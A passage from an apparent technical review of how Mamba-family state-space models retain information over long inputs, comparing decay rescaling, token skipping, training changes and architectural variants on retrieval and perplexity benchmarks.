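### A or its logarithm

Mamba stores A as the logarithm of its absolute value. *Mamba Modulation* describes its calibration as scaling A in the text and tables but as scaling log(A) in the figure captions, and its appendix contains both versions. The table shows how the effects of the two operations differ for three values of |A|.

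| Original \|A\| | A times 2 | log\|A\| times 2 | log\|A\| times 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 32 | 256 | 4 |

Doubling A doubles every head's decay rate. Doubling log |A| squares |A|, so heads with |A| above 1 decay faster and those with |A| below 1 decay more slowly. Halving log |A| slows the fast heads and speeds up the slow ones, which brings their decay rates closer together. The method's stated aim is to lower the decay factors near 1 and raise those near 0, and of these three operations only halving log |A| does both.

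A single factor on Δ changes all the decay rates in a layer by the same proportion, so it cannot change their ratios. If the researchers scaled log(A), the advantage over Δ could be real, even in Mamba-2, but it would come from changing the ratios between heads and not from a general superiority of A over Δ. The calibrated factors do not appear in the paper's tables or text, and the low perplexities alone do not show whether the treated heads forget faster or more slowly than before.

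### Low perplexity without recall

An appendix test by Azizi and colleagues shows that a model can have low perplexity and still recall poorly. They fine-tuned Mamba2-780M on 0.8 billion tokens of PG-19, carrying the state over from one training sequence to the next. At 64,000 tokens of the Pile, this model had a perplexity of 5.16, almost as good as the calibrated model's 5.00, but it retrieved only 5.7 percent of passkeys.

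The calibrated model retrieved 91.3 percent of the passkeys, but the comparison is uneven because Azizi and colleagues fit its factors to passkey prompts and fine-tuned the other model on books. The factors that gave good perplexity also differed from those that gave good retrieval. Neither paper reports whether factors fitted to ordinary text improve retrieval.

For the passkey tests, Azizi and colleagues used gradients and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. They then tested seven lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the passkey at five depths in each. The score is the percentage of these 35 retrievals that succeed, so each is worth 2.9 points. They tried three ways of sharing the factors in Mamba-130M.

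| What has its own factor | Number of factors | Score (%) | Correct out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel | 36,800 | 91.4 | 32 |
| Each token | 98,300 | 62.8 | 22 |
| Each layer | 24 | 22.8 | 8 |

Twenty-four factors were enough to keep this model's perplexity at 5.72 on 64,000 tokens, but not to make it retrieve passkeys. This may be partly because the perplexity test used separate factors for each length, while the passkey test used the same factors for all lengths. Factors for individual channels have an advantage because they can lengthen one channel's memory without changing another's. The 98,300 factors for tokens match 24 layers times 4,096 positions, so each apparently belongs to a fixed position in the prompt. Such factors would be of little use when the passkey can be anywhere and the text can be 16 times as long.

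With a scaling factor for each channel, Mamba-130M retrieved more passkeys than the same model after one epoch of full fine-tuning (25 of 35) and more than DeciMamba (30 of 35). With Mamba-1.4B, the calibrated model retrieved 28, which differs by only one or two from full fine-tuning (29) and DeciMamba (26).

The result for Mamba-130M is good evidence of longer recall on this task. Even if the model found every passkey in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, it must have found at least seven of the ten at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The Mamba-130M that Ben-Kish and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000-token prompts found none at 32,000.

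Longer retention may not fully explain the improvement. Scaling a channel's Δ by s also scales its output by s, so calibration, which allows factors as low as 0.001, can almost silence a channel. Some of the improvement could come from silencing channels that interfere with the passkey, even if no channel remembers it for longer. Multiplying each channel's output by a factor while leaving its decay unchanged would test this.

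Scaling A avoids the problem because the writes keep their full strength. *Mamba Modulation* trained only the scaling factors on passkey prompts of 4,096 tokens, with one factor per channel in Mamba and one per head in Mamba-2. It counted a combination of length and depth as solved only if the model answered every example correctly. Small Mamba models did slightly better with factors on Δ, and the largest ones did better with factors on A. In Mamba-2, scaling A was better in nearly every case and matched full fine-tuning. Changing the decay can thus extend retrieval without silencing any channels, at least when the factors are trained on the task.

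Both papers also report gains on LongBench. Azizi and colleagues used one factor per layer and raised the average over seven tasks from 12.9 to 18.9 for Mamba-1.4B and from 10.9 to 16.9 for Mamba2-780M. In *Mamba Modulation*, the average for Mamba2-2.7B rose from 8.75 to 13.60 with factors on Δ and to 14.98 with factors on A.

Nearly all of the difference between the two scalings came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Scaling A scored 5.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 1.63 for scaling Δ, and 11.18 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 5.99. Both tasks require the model to combine facts from several documents, so better recall is a plausible explanation. But on TriviaQA, whose texts are almost as long as HotpotQA's, neither method improved on the unscaled model's score of 10.6.

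The LongBench gains may also come partly from calibrating on the same tasks used for testing. Azizi and colleagues calibrated the factors on ten examples from each task, all between 4,000 and 8,000 words long, and tested on the remaining examples in that range. The factors could have adapted to the form of the questions and answers as well as to the length of the text. Testing the same factors on examples that fit within the training length would help separate these effects, because a gain of the same size there could not come from a longer memory.

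## Can skipping unimportant tokens preserve older information?

A model can also preserve older information by skipping some tokens in the recurrence. A skipped token has a decay factor of 1 and writes nothing to the state, as if its step size were zero, so it adds nothing to ΣΔ. If a layer skips enough tokens, ΣΔ stays within the range seen in training even on a much longer input. DeciMamba and LongMamba do this in pretrained models, using Δ to decide which tokens to skip. Both improve retrieval well beyond the training length, but there is less evidence that Δ identifies the right tokens to skip.

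Tokens with the smallest steps are the safest to skip because the layer writes little from them, but each also causes little decay, so skipping it preserves little older information. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps of 0.0005 and ten of 0.2, with A = −1, skipping the thousand lowers ΣΔ from 2.5 to 2 and raises retention only from 0.08 to 0.14. Skipping the ten would raise retention far more, but the layer writes those tokens most strongly. The approach works best when many small steps make up a large part of ΣΔ.

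### How DeciMamba chooses tokens

Ben-Kish and colleagues assume that a long text contains about as much useful information as a training sequence, plus more noise. A layer should then need no more tokens than it received in training. In each layer where DeciMamba skips tokens, it follows three steps:

1. Average Δ over all channels to give each token one score.
2. Keep the P tokens with the highest scores and run the recurrence on those alone.
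3. Pass only these tokens to the next layer, which may reduce their number again.

The number of tokens kept is

P_s = L_base · β^s,

where s counts the skipping layers from zero, L_base is the number kept in the first of them, and β is a factor of at most 1. For passkey retrieval, L_base was 2,000 and β was 0.5, so successive layers kept 2,000 tokens, then 1,000, then 500, down to a minimum of 20.

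P shrinks to make the model faster. Averaged over the passkey tests, the model succeeded every time when P stayed at 2,000 and 97.5 percent of the time when P shrank, compared with 55 percent for untreated Mamba. Setting P as a fixed number rather than a share of the input matters more. When each layer kept half of its tokens, the model could retrieve passkeys only from inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, instead of 128,000. Layer 17 had received 65 tokens in training but received 1,002 on an input of 32,000, so it was again working beyond its training range.

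The method skips tokens in the layers with the longest reach, as measured by the Mamba Mean Distance. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, skipping worked best when it began at layer 12. The model failed completely when skipping began at layer 8, where most tokens still have fairly large step sizes and the score separates them poorly. When skipping began much later than layer 12, the model did little better than Mamba without skipping.

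DeciMamba skips tokens only while the model reads the prompt, and generated tokens go through the ordinary recurrence. Skipping tokens during generation as well barely changed the score for summarizing government reports (14.7 instead of 14.9), probably because the summaries were only about 500 tokens long. Since the ranking needs the scores of all the tokens in the prompt, the method doesn't suit a continuous stream of input.

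### DeciMamba's results

In the passkey test, the fine-tuned Mamba-130M worked on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. With DeciMamba, the same model found every passkey at all five tested positions in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, 64 times the training length. This test suits DeciMamba especially well because the model can discard everything except five digits and the instructions.

The models were trained on the document test with 11 documents, and DeciMamba made no difference when they were tested with about that many. With 100 documents, it raised accuracy from 5.7 to 37.0 percent. With 160, it raised accuracy from 0.3 to only 5.3 percent. Every document begins with a copy of the query, so a layer can take the query into account when it computes the step sizes for that document. Most real prompts contain the question only once, often at the end.

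Ben-Kish and colleagues applied DeciMamba to an instruction-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters, without further training, and tested it on LongBench. Scores rose on 13 of 16 tasks, including TriviaQA (from 3.9 to 12.6) and government reports (from 9.8 to 14.9), but fell on summaries of meetings and of short dialogues. The model still did worse on longer inputs. On government reports, it scored 27.4 for inputs under 4,000 words, 19.4 for those between 4,000 and 8,000, and 7.8 for those over 8,000.

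DeciMamba also roughly halves the time needed to read a long prompt, from 8.2 to 4.2 seconds for 512,000 tokens in the 130-million-parameter model. The first half of the layers still process the whole text, while the rest process so few tokens that they take almost no time.

### How LongMamba sets its threshold

DeciMamba removes a token from every channel of a layer, including channels that only handle nearby text. LongMamba skips tokens only in global channels, which Ye and colleagues identify by their retention over the training length. In these channels, LongMamba sets the decay factor to 1 and the write to 0 whenever Δ_t is below a threshold g. The token remains in the sequence, so local channels still process it and later layers still receive it.

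Each channel has its own threshold, which rises with the length of the input. Ye and colleagues set it so that retention over the whole input matches retention over a training sequence. They measure the distribution of Δ on five training texts, assume that longer texts have the same distribution, and calculate a threshold for every 1,000 tokens of input length.

The earlier channel, with A = −1 and an average step of 0.001, has a ΣΔ of 2 over a training length of 2,000 tokens and 16 over an input of 16,000. The threshold has to reduce ΣΔ for the longer input to 2. The table shows one possible distribution of step sizes with this average.

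| Step size | Share of tokens | Number in 16,000 tokens | Contribution to ΣΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 80% | 12,800 | 6.4 |
| 0.0025 | 19% | 3,040 | 7.6 |
| 0.0125 | 1% | 160 | 2.0 |

A threshold of 0.005 keeps only the 160 largest steps, with a ΣΔ of exactly 2. The input is eight times the training length, but the channel has to skip 99 percent of it to restore the retention it had in training, as LongMamba does, because the tokens it keeps cause the most decay. DeciMamba instead restores the number of tokens seen in training. In a layer with only this channel, its rule would keep the 2,000 largest steps, giving a ΣΔ of 6.6 and a retention of about 0.001.

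LongMamba's calculation depends on Δ having the same distribution in long texts as in short ones. If Δ grows later in the text, as it seems to in the long-range layers of unmodified Mamba-130M, more tokens pass the threshold and ΣΔ exceeds its target. The calculation also requires knowing the input length in advance.

LongMamba saves no computation, since every token still passes through every layer. It increases prompt processing time by up to 4.5 percent on average.

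### LongMamba's results

Ye and colleagues tested retrieval on RULER with Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. LongMamba raised average accuracy from 7.00 to 31.58 percent at 16,000 tokens and from 2.72 to 13.83 percent at 32,000. These averages exclude two of the 13 tasks, on which neither version scored above zero. Including them lowers the averages at 16,000 tokens to 5.92 and 26.72 percent.

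The gains were uneven. At 32,000 tokens, filtering raised the share of passkeys the model found in essays from zero to 73 percent. Accuracy at returning several values hidden under one key was 58 percent at 16,000 tokens but below 1 percent at 32,000. Filtering lowered accuracy at identifying the most frequent words from 13.7 to 0.7 percent at 16,000 tokens.

LongMamba helped much less on a model without attention. In *LAMB*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Mamba2-1.3B at 16,000 tokens, and it raised average accuracy from 0.27 to 10.82 percent. Most of that average came from one task, in which the model found a passkey in repeated filler with 100 percent accuracy. When essays replaced the filler, it scored 2 percent. Zamba2's attention layers may therefore have contributed to its better results.

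On LongBench-E, untreated Mamba-1.4B averaged 8.37, DeciMamba 13.38 and LongMamba 17.33. Four of the 13 tasks account for about nine tenths of LongMamba's gain over the untreated model: two on code completion, one on classifying questions from examples, and TriviaQA. LongMamba raised the score on LCC, one of the code tasks, from 16.4 to 46.3, but the score on matching a summary to its passage hardly changed (4.6 to 4.8). The next line of code often depends on the lines just before it, so part of the gain may come from repairing the model's handling of recent text.

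The threshold that defines a global channel is another reason to doubt that LongMamba works mainly by preserving the beginning of the text. For Mamba-1.4B, the threshold is a retention of only 10^−30, or a time constant of about 29 tokens. For a channel at this limit, on an input eight times the training length, the filter restores retention to 10^−30, which preserves nothing usable from the first token. But it also stretches the time constant to about 230 tokens of the original text, so the channel can remember somewhat more of the recent past.

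Ye and colleagues chose this threshold from 11 candidates by average score on LongBench-E, the benchmark on which they report the result. They did not release their tuning code, as *Mamba Modulation* points out. But tuning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In Mamba2-1.3B, 16 thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.075 gave averages of 14.9 to 17.3, all far above the untreated model's 8.2. The four-point lead over DeciMamba is less certain, because they chose LongMamba's settings partly by its scores on this benchmark. They did not tune on RULER, so its results are a better test of the method.

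### Is Δ a good measure of importance?

The argument for using Δ to judge a token's importance is that the model already computes it and uses it to control how much the token changes the state. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) interprets Δ as how long the model processes each word. *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba* (2025) averages Δ over channels to decide which parts of an image to keep.

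However, the step sizes (Δ) that mark a passkey in layer 16 of Mamba-130M become noisy beyond about 10,000 tokens, where the score is most needed. DeciMamba probably avoids this by skipping tokens in earlier layers. Since it succeeds at 128,000 tokens, Δ in the first skipping layer must still have distinguished the passkey at that length. The noise in layer 16 may then come from failures in the layers just below it, which would also explain why skipping helps little when it starts too late. A passkey stands out from ordinary text, though, so this doesn't show that Δ would remain reliable for less conspicuous facts.

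A score based on Δ also ignores B, C and the retention, which help to determine a token's weight in later outputs. In a global channel of Mamba2-1.3B, Ye, Wang and colleagues measured how much each of 512 prompt tokens contributed to the next 32 generated tokens. A fifth of the tokens received about 80 percent of the hidden attention. They then kept a fifth of the tokens using each of two scores, one based on Δ and the other on the weights that the last 32 prompt tokens gave to earlier ones. The tokens selected by the second score received about four times as much of the hidden attention as those selected by the first.

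Since no choice could keep more than about 80 percent, Δ must have kept at most about 20 percent, which is what a random fifth of the tokens would keep on average. Decay can explain only part of this, because a global channel in this model retains almost half or more of a token's contribution after 512 tokens. But the test measures a channel's weights, and a token with little weight in one channel may still matter to the model.

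Δ did slightly better in a test of whole-model accuracy. Kubaty, Saladkou and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Run*, dropped image tokens from Cobra-3B, a vision-language model built on Mamba, until the language model needed only 10 percent of its usual computation. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 65.8 percent with all tokens, 57.4 with uniformly selected tokens and 58.6 with the tokens that had the largest Δ in the first layer. Selecting by Δ was the best of the methods that needed no training, but it beat uniform selection by only 1.2 points. A trained selector reached 61.1. The experiment tested efficiency, not long memory, and first-layer Δ may be a poor guide to which tokens matter, as it was in DeciMamba.

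Kubaty and colleagues also point out that removing tokens changes which tokens the short convolution combines. When DeciMamba keeps 2,000 tokens out of 128,000, neighbours in the shortened sequence are on average 64 positions apart in the original text. Later layers therefore apply a convolution learned on adjacent words to words from different sentences. In Cobra, a selector trained as though removed tokens left empty slots in the convolution scored 58.4, while one whose training accounted for the new neighbours scored 61.1. LongMamba avoids this problem because it leaves the tokens in place.

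### Choosing tokens after reading the question

A layer computes Δ when it reads a token, so a score based on Δ cannot depend on a question that comes later. LAMB, proposed by Ye, Wang and colleagues, scores tokens by the weights they receive from the last 32 tokens of the prompt, which often contain the question. These weights normally favour recent tokens, so LAMB replaces the retention between each pair of tokens with the channel's retention over the training length. It then removes weak weights as noise, adds up the rest over all global channels, and averages each token's total with those of its neighbours. On RULER, each Mamba-2 block kept the 512 highest-scoring tokens and the last 32.

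At 16,000 tokens, LAMB raised Mamba2-1.3B's average accuracy on RULER to 33.96 percent, compared with 10.82 percent for LongMamba. Without averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, LAMB's accuracy was only 4.52 percent. Averaging makes the method keep whole passages instead of scattered tokens, and a number hidden in the text is of little use without the words that identify it. Averaging might also improve a score based on Δ, so the difference between LAMB and LongMamba does not show how much better the attention-based score is by itself.

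LAMB also identified 47 percent of the most frequent words, compared with 2 percent for LongMamba, so discarding most of a text does not necessarily prevent a model from doing a counting task. LAMB's advantage is smaller on more realistic material. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports average LongBench-E scores of 19.7 for LAMB and 17.3 for LongMamba with Mamba2-1.3B, and 18.8 and 18.5 with the 780-million-parameter model.

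### Less decay or less content?

Skipping a token removes both its decay and its writes, so an improvement can come from longer retention or from less interference. In one experiment, Ben-Kish and colleagues had Mamba-1.4B keep 8,000 randomly chosen tokens at layer 12. On long inputs, perplexity was lower than when the model processed the full text, though higher than when it chose tokens by Δ. They conclude that the model is highly sensitive to its limited reach. But random selection reduces the old content in the state by about the same proportion as it reduces ΣΔ, so the result fits both explanations.

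Wang, Luo and colleagues reduced decay without skipping tokens, by adjusting Δ with a factor computed from the model's state. Their modified Mamba-2 had lower perplexity than LongMamba at every tested length, averaging 13.0 compared with 13.7. But it scored only 9.6 on LongBench, compared with 13.7 for LongMamba and 7.1 for unmodified Mamba-2, so lower decay alone did not give the full benefit of skipping. LongMamba may have scored higher because skipping keeps irrelevant tokens out of the state, but the gap could also arise because adjusting Δ changes how strongly the model writes useful tokens.

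Stronger evidence that reducing the content helps comes from models working within their training range. In *Overflow Prevention*, Ben-Kish and colleagues divide a long text into chunks and run the model on each one separately, together with the instructions and the question. They discard chunks for which the model outputs that the answer is missing. The model then answers from the remaining chunk that gives the most confident prediction of the first answer token. This raised the overall LongBench scores of Falcon3-Mamba 7B by 14 percent and Falcon Mamba 7B by 28 percent, although most of the test texts were no longer than the models' training sequences. With this method, accuracy on the 1,200-token associative recall test no longer fell as the number of facts increased.

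Reading in chunks reduces both how far back the model must remember and how much it must store, so an improvement from it does not rule out decay. The method also cannot combine facts from different chunks. On the harder LongBench v2, where each question has four possible answers, Falcon Mamba's score rose from 2.8 to 27.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

*Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compares DeciMamba's token skipping with further training of the same base model on paraphrased text. The further training gave LongBench scores that were 8.1 points higher on average.

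## Which changes to training or architecture lengthen the memory?

Rescaling the decay and skipping tokens are fixes applied after training. Other methods change the training or the architecture, which can alter the decay, the range of states that occur in training, or the capacity of the state. About 100 extra training steps of the right kind are enough to stop the breakdown on long inputs, but lengthening recall has proved harder.

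### States the model never met in training

A model's state may look different late in a long input, even though ordinary text looks much the same at any position. In Mamba-2 130M, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at 8,192 tokens as at 2,048, the training length. According to their unexplored-states hypothesis, models fail on long inputs because the recurrence leads to states that never occurred in training. Every training sequence starts from an empty state and ends after 2,048 tokens, so the model only learns to handle the states that arise within that span, and training for longer fits it more closely to them.

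The hypothesis does not specify what is wrong with the new states, but it fits best with slow decay. A layer whose memory decays within a few hundred tokens reaches its typical states well before token 2,048, so a longer text produces few new ones.

If the hypothesis is right, training from other starting states should help. A starting state h_0 adds one term to the state at token t, h_0 times its retention through token t, and leaves the rest of the recurrence unchanged. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared four ways of choosing h_0. With each, they trained the released Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, and tested perplexity on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

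| Starting state | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the same in every layer | slightly better | still fails | still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of each head's final states | much better | much better | still fails |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence (state passing) | stable | stable | stable |
| Final state of the previous chunk of the same text (truncated backpropagation through time) | stable | stable | stable |

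More realistic starting states gave better results. Fitted noise matches the size of real states in each head but lacks the dependencies between their values, which may matter more in larger models. State passing worked about as well as truncated backpropagation, so the models needed neither long texts in order nor the long training sequences that Chen and colleagues' formula requires. With 500 training steps, perplexity stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens.

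These methods change the range of states seen in training, and the model learns to adjust its updates. After state passing, the standard deviation of the 130M model's state hardly changed beyond 2,048 tokens. Removing the start of a long text also affected the treated models' predictions less than before.

That last result suggests a limit to both methods. Neither directly trains a layer to keep a fact for more than 2,048 tokens. In state passing, the starting state comes from an unrelated text, so the model does best to ignore it. In truncated backpropagation, the earlier text is relevant, but the gradient stops at the boundary between chunks. The model can therefore learn to read what it has stored, but training cannot use an error in one chunk to correct how the model stored a fact in an earlier one.

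### Stable loss and longer recall

A model that behaved like a sliding window would also have a stable loss, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu added three tests of recall.

The first was BABILong, which tests simple reasoning over facts hidden in long texts. State passing and truncated backpropagation both improved the scores of Mamba-2 780M, which were reasonable on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Part of this gain could come from repairing the model's handling of recent text, since the model breaks down at such lengths without either method.

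Passkey retrieval gives clearer evidence of distant recall. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fine-tuned the 780M model on passkey prompts of 2,048 tokens, with its state initialized to fitted noise, and it then found every passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens. Models trained with fitted noise solved the task at lengths at least twice as long as models with ordinary fine-tuning could. However, fine-tuning on the task also taught the model what to keep and what to ignore.

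In the third test, small models learned to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and then had to copy sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27 to 47 percent, though the result varied considerably between runs.

However, the model that Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned on books with carried-over states kept a low perplexity but rarely retrieved a passkey. Exposure to realistic states seems to restore normal behaviour on long inputs, but long recall also depends on whether the training rewards it.

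### Dropout and weight decay

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, 2026) treat the breakdown as overfitting to the training length, and they tested two standard methods for reducing it. Weight decay, which is unrelated to the decay of the state, shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

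The Mamba-2 models had 85 million parameters and were trained on sequences of about 1,000 tokens. The table gives their accuracy in percent on RULER's simplest retrieval task.

| Training | 1k | 2k | 4k |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 72.3 | 30.5 | 1.1 |
| Without weight decay or dropout | 91.2 | 50.6 | 1.1 |
| With dropout | 90.3 | 43.4 | 10.5 |
| With variance-preserving dropout | 88.9 | 76.4 | 30.2 |

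Weight decay lowered accuracy even at the training length, so it harmed retrieval in general. It also made accuracy fall faster with length. At 2,000 tokens, the model with weight decay kept 42 percent of its original accuracy, while the model without it kept 55 percent. Ordinary dropout helped only at 4,000 tokens. The variance-preserving version, which rescales and shifts the remaining numbers to keep their mean and variance, helped at both 2,000 and 4,000.

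The researchers then trained a released Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters on another 0.5 billion tokens and tested it on all of RULER.

| Further training | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| With weight decay | 42.0 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Without weight decay or dropout | 42.2 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With dropout | 48.9 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
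| With variance-preserving dropout | 50.9 | 26.3 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |

At 8,000 tokens, four times the training length, dropout doubled the score. Some of this gain was general, because the score at 2,000 tokens rose too. But the model with dropout kept 37 percent of its 2,000-token score at 8,000 tokens, while the original kept 22 percent. Dropout also extended perfect retrieval on the simplest task from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Weight decay made almost no difference here, perhaps because the additional training was too short for it to do harm.

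It matters whether dropout comes before or after normalisation, which divides a vector by its root mean square. Networks usually apply dropout first. If it removes a fifth of the numbers and enlarges the others to compensate, the mean square of the vector rises by 25 percent, so normalisation makes the average signal 11 percent smaller in training than in use. The difference is smaller in a real network, where dropout affects only part of the vector. Vasylenko and colleagues avoided this mismatch by applying dropout after normalisation. With the usual placement, the RULER score at 16,000 tokens was only 2.6.

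Dropout probably works by widening the range of states seen in training. In Mamba-2, it comes just before the layer that computes x, B, C and Δ, so it changes both what is written to the state and how fast the state decays. This explanation is an inference, because the experiments measured accuracy, not states or retention. The same study found that transformers also lose length generalization as training continues, and that they lose it sooner with weight decay. Transformers have no recurrent state, so unfamiliar states cannot be the only way a model overfits to its training length.

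### One decay factor of 1 and another of 0

Polarization changes the decay directly. In each channel's state, Wang and colleagues fix one entry's decay factor at 1 and another's at 0, and leave the rest learnable. The first entry does not decay, so its step size still controls how strongly each new token is added but no longer erases older ones. The second entry contains only the current token.

The second entry addresses over-smoothing, the problem that Wang and colleagues blame for the poor results of very deep models. Each state is a kind of running average of the writes so far, and averages over nearly the same tokens resemble one another. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest difference between any two states in a sequence of T tokens is at most

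1 − A_min^(T−1)

times the largest difference between any two writes, where A_min is the smallest decay factor in the layer. They conclude that decay factors near 1 preserve old content but blur the differences between tokens, so a layer needs factors at both extremes.

The theorem only weakly supports this in real models. For 2,048 tokens, the bound is 0.19 if A_min is 0.9999 but above 0.999999 if A_min is 0.99, so it guarantees noticeable smoothing only when even the fastest-decaying entry decays very slowly. The proof also assumes that a decay factor and its step size sum to at most 1. Since exp(−|A|Δ) is greater than 1 − |A|Δ, the sum exceeds 1 whenever |A| is 1 or less, as it is for the slowest-decaying entry at Mamba's initialisation.

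Their measurements are more convincing. In a Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters, the states differed less from one another than the writes did, and the outputs of deeper layers became more alike faster than in a transformer of the same size.

The associative recall results show how the two fixed factors interact with depth. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Fixed decay factors | Layers | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
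|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| One at 1 | 2 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| One at 0 | 2 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| One at 0 | 4 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| Both | 2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| Both | 4 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

With two layers, only the permanent entry helped. Doubling the depth brought no benefit without fixed factors, but with an entry fixed at 0 it raised accuracy on 256 pairs from 36.6 to 52.2 percent. This fits the over-smoothing argument.

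The risk is in much longer texts, because an entry with a decay factor of 1 never clears and interference in it grows as long as the model keeps writing to it. Such an entry is an extreme case of the slow heads that Chen and colleagues blame for the breakdown. A list of 256 pairs is too short to show whether the other entries could compensate for this interference.

### Rotating the state in Mamba-3

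Mamba-3 adds a rotation to the decay. It groups the entries of the state into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane, or equivalently a complex number. At every token, the layer multiplies each pair by the decay factor and rotates it by an angle computed from the input.

Rotation changes the direction of the stored content but not its length, so retention is the same as without rotation. If r is the retention of token j at token i, and R is the rotation by the sum of the angles in between, the match between the read vector C_i and the stored write vector B_j is r C_i · R B_j instead of r C_i · B_j. Two tokens with the same write vector therefore end up stored in different directions if the layer has rotated the state between them.

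Rotating the state can limit the build-up of old content. If a head has a time constant of 2,000 tokens and makes the same write at every token, its state grows to about 2,000 times the write without rotation. If the state also turns by 0.1 radians per token, successive writes point in different directions and largely cancel, so the state levels off at about ten times the write. Rotation therefore mainly reduces interference, which limits the state's useful capacity. It does not prevent exponential forgetting, since the recency theorem of Wang and colleagues also covers complex-valued states.

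*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* tests the benefit of rotation with pairs of models trained with and without it. The models had 187 or 444 million parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,000. Those with rotation did better on PG-19 up to 64,000 tokens, and they had lower perplexity beyond the training length on most of four other collections of text, code and mathematics.

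The evidence for better recall is mixed. On LongBench-E, rotation barely changed the average score of the smaller models (9.5 with it and 9.8 without) but raised that of the larger ones from 10.6 to 13.2. All of that gain came from the three tasks that involve learning from examples and the two on code completion. The average across the other eight tasks was slightly lower with rotation, and scores fell on both synthetic tasks. Rotation may have improved how the model uses its context without extending how far back it can find a fact.

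The Mamba-3 models without rotation also stayed stable far beyond 2,000 tokens, which the researchers could not explain. Long training had destroyed this stability in a small Mamba-2 after about 150 tokens per parameter, though that model was trained on sequences half as long. These Mamba-3 models were trained on about 535 and 225 tokens per parameter. Something other than rotation in the new design or its training must therefore contribute to stability.

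The researchers also set the angles to zero in trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, leaving the decay factors unchanged. In the simpler of two Mamba-3 variants, this tripled perplexity at 2,000 tokens and multiplied it by 41 at 64,000. Old content and new writes pointed in more similar directions, as the cancellation argument predicts, but the state was only 24 percent larger, which seems too little to explain the damage. The model had probably also learned to use the angles to distinguish stored items, so without them it could not read its state properly.

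### Enlarging the state after training

A larger state increases capacity but slows training. *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore enlarges the state only after most of the training. In Mamba-2 1.3B, it increases the length of B and C from 128 to 512 numbers in four of the 48 layers, which quadruples the state of those layers. The new weights add less than 1 percent to the model's parameters. The paper reports that the total state size rises from 25.0 to 37.4 million numbers, though quadrupling the state of four layers would give only about 31 million.

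Both the enlarged model and an unmodified one were then trained on 10 billion more tokens, in 64,000-token sequences. The table gives their accuracy in percent at retrieving a seven-digit number from essays.

| Input length | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83 | 43 | 30 | 9 |
| Enlarged | 94 | 61 | 32 | 9 |

The larger state helped at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, barely helped at 16,000, and made no difference at 32,000. On questions about documents of up to 2,000 tokens, it raised average accuracy only from 49.5 to 50.1 percent. The models averaged 33.2 and 39.2 percent over lengths of up to 64,000 tokens, which implies that both retrieved almost nothing at 64,000, the length of their new training sequences. Training on long sequences was therefore not enough to produce long recall, even with the larger state.

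Some of the gain may also come from a change in decay. Shen and colleagues reset A, all the weights for B and C, and the step-size bias in the enlarged layers, because keeping the old weights gave worse results. The four layers so began the additional training with new decay rates as well as larger states. Resetting the same parameters without enlarging the state would show how much each change contributes.

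Enlarging more layers sharply lowered performance, which Shen and colleagues attribute to too little additional training for so many new weights. Expanding the state after training also doesn't show how a model would behave if it had been trained with the larger state from the start.

### Influence that falls as a power of distance

Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, replaces the recurrence with one that uses attention. At each token, the layer first computes an ordinary attention output f_t. It then adds a weighted average of all its own earlier outputs:

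s_t = f_t + γ_t Σ_(j<t) α_(t,j) s_j.

The weights α_(t,j) come from a second attention calculation and add up to 1, and γ_t is a number between −1 and 1 computed from the input. In Mamba, a token's contribution is multiplied by every later decay factor in turn. In Sessa, it can also go directly to any later position and from there to positions further on, so it reaches the output by many routes.

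The case in which the weights are all equal shows why this slows forgetting. Suppose γ is constant and positive, and follow the influence of f at the first token. Let S_t be the sum of its influences on all outputs up to token t. The next output receives γ/t of the sum so far, so

S_t = (1 + γ/t) S_(t−1).

This sum grows roughly as t^γ, so the influence on a single output falls as t^(γ−1). With γ = 0.5, it falls as the inverse square root of distance. The table compares this with exponential decay and with a single attention layer that spreads its weight evenly.

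| Distance from the first token | Exponential decay, time constant 1,000 | Even attention | Sessa, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | less than 10^−43 | 0.00001 | 0.0018 |

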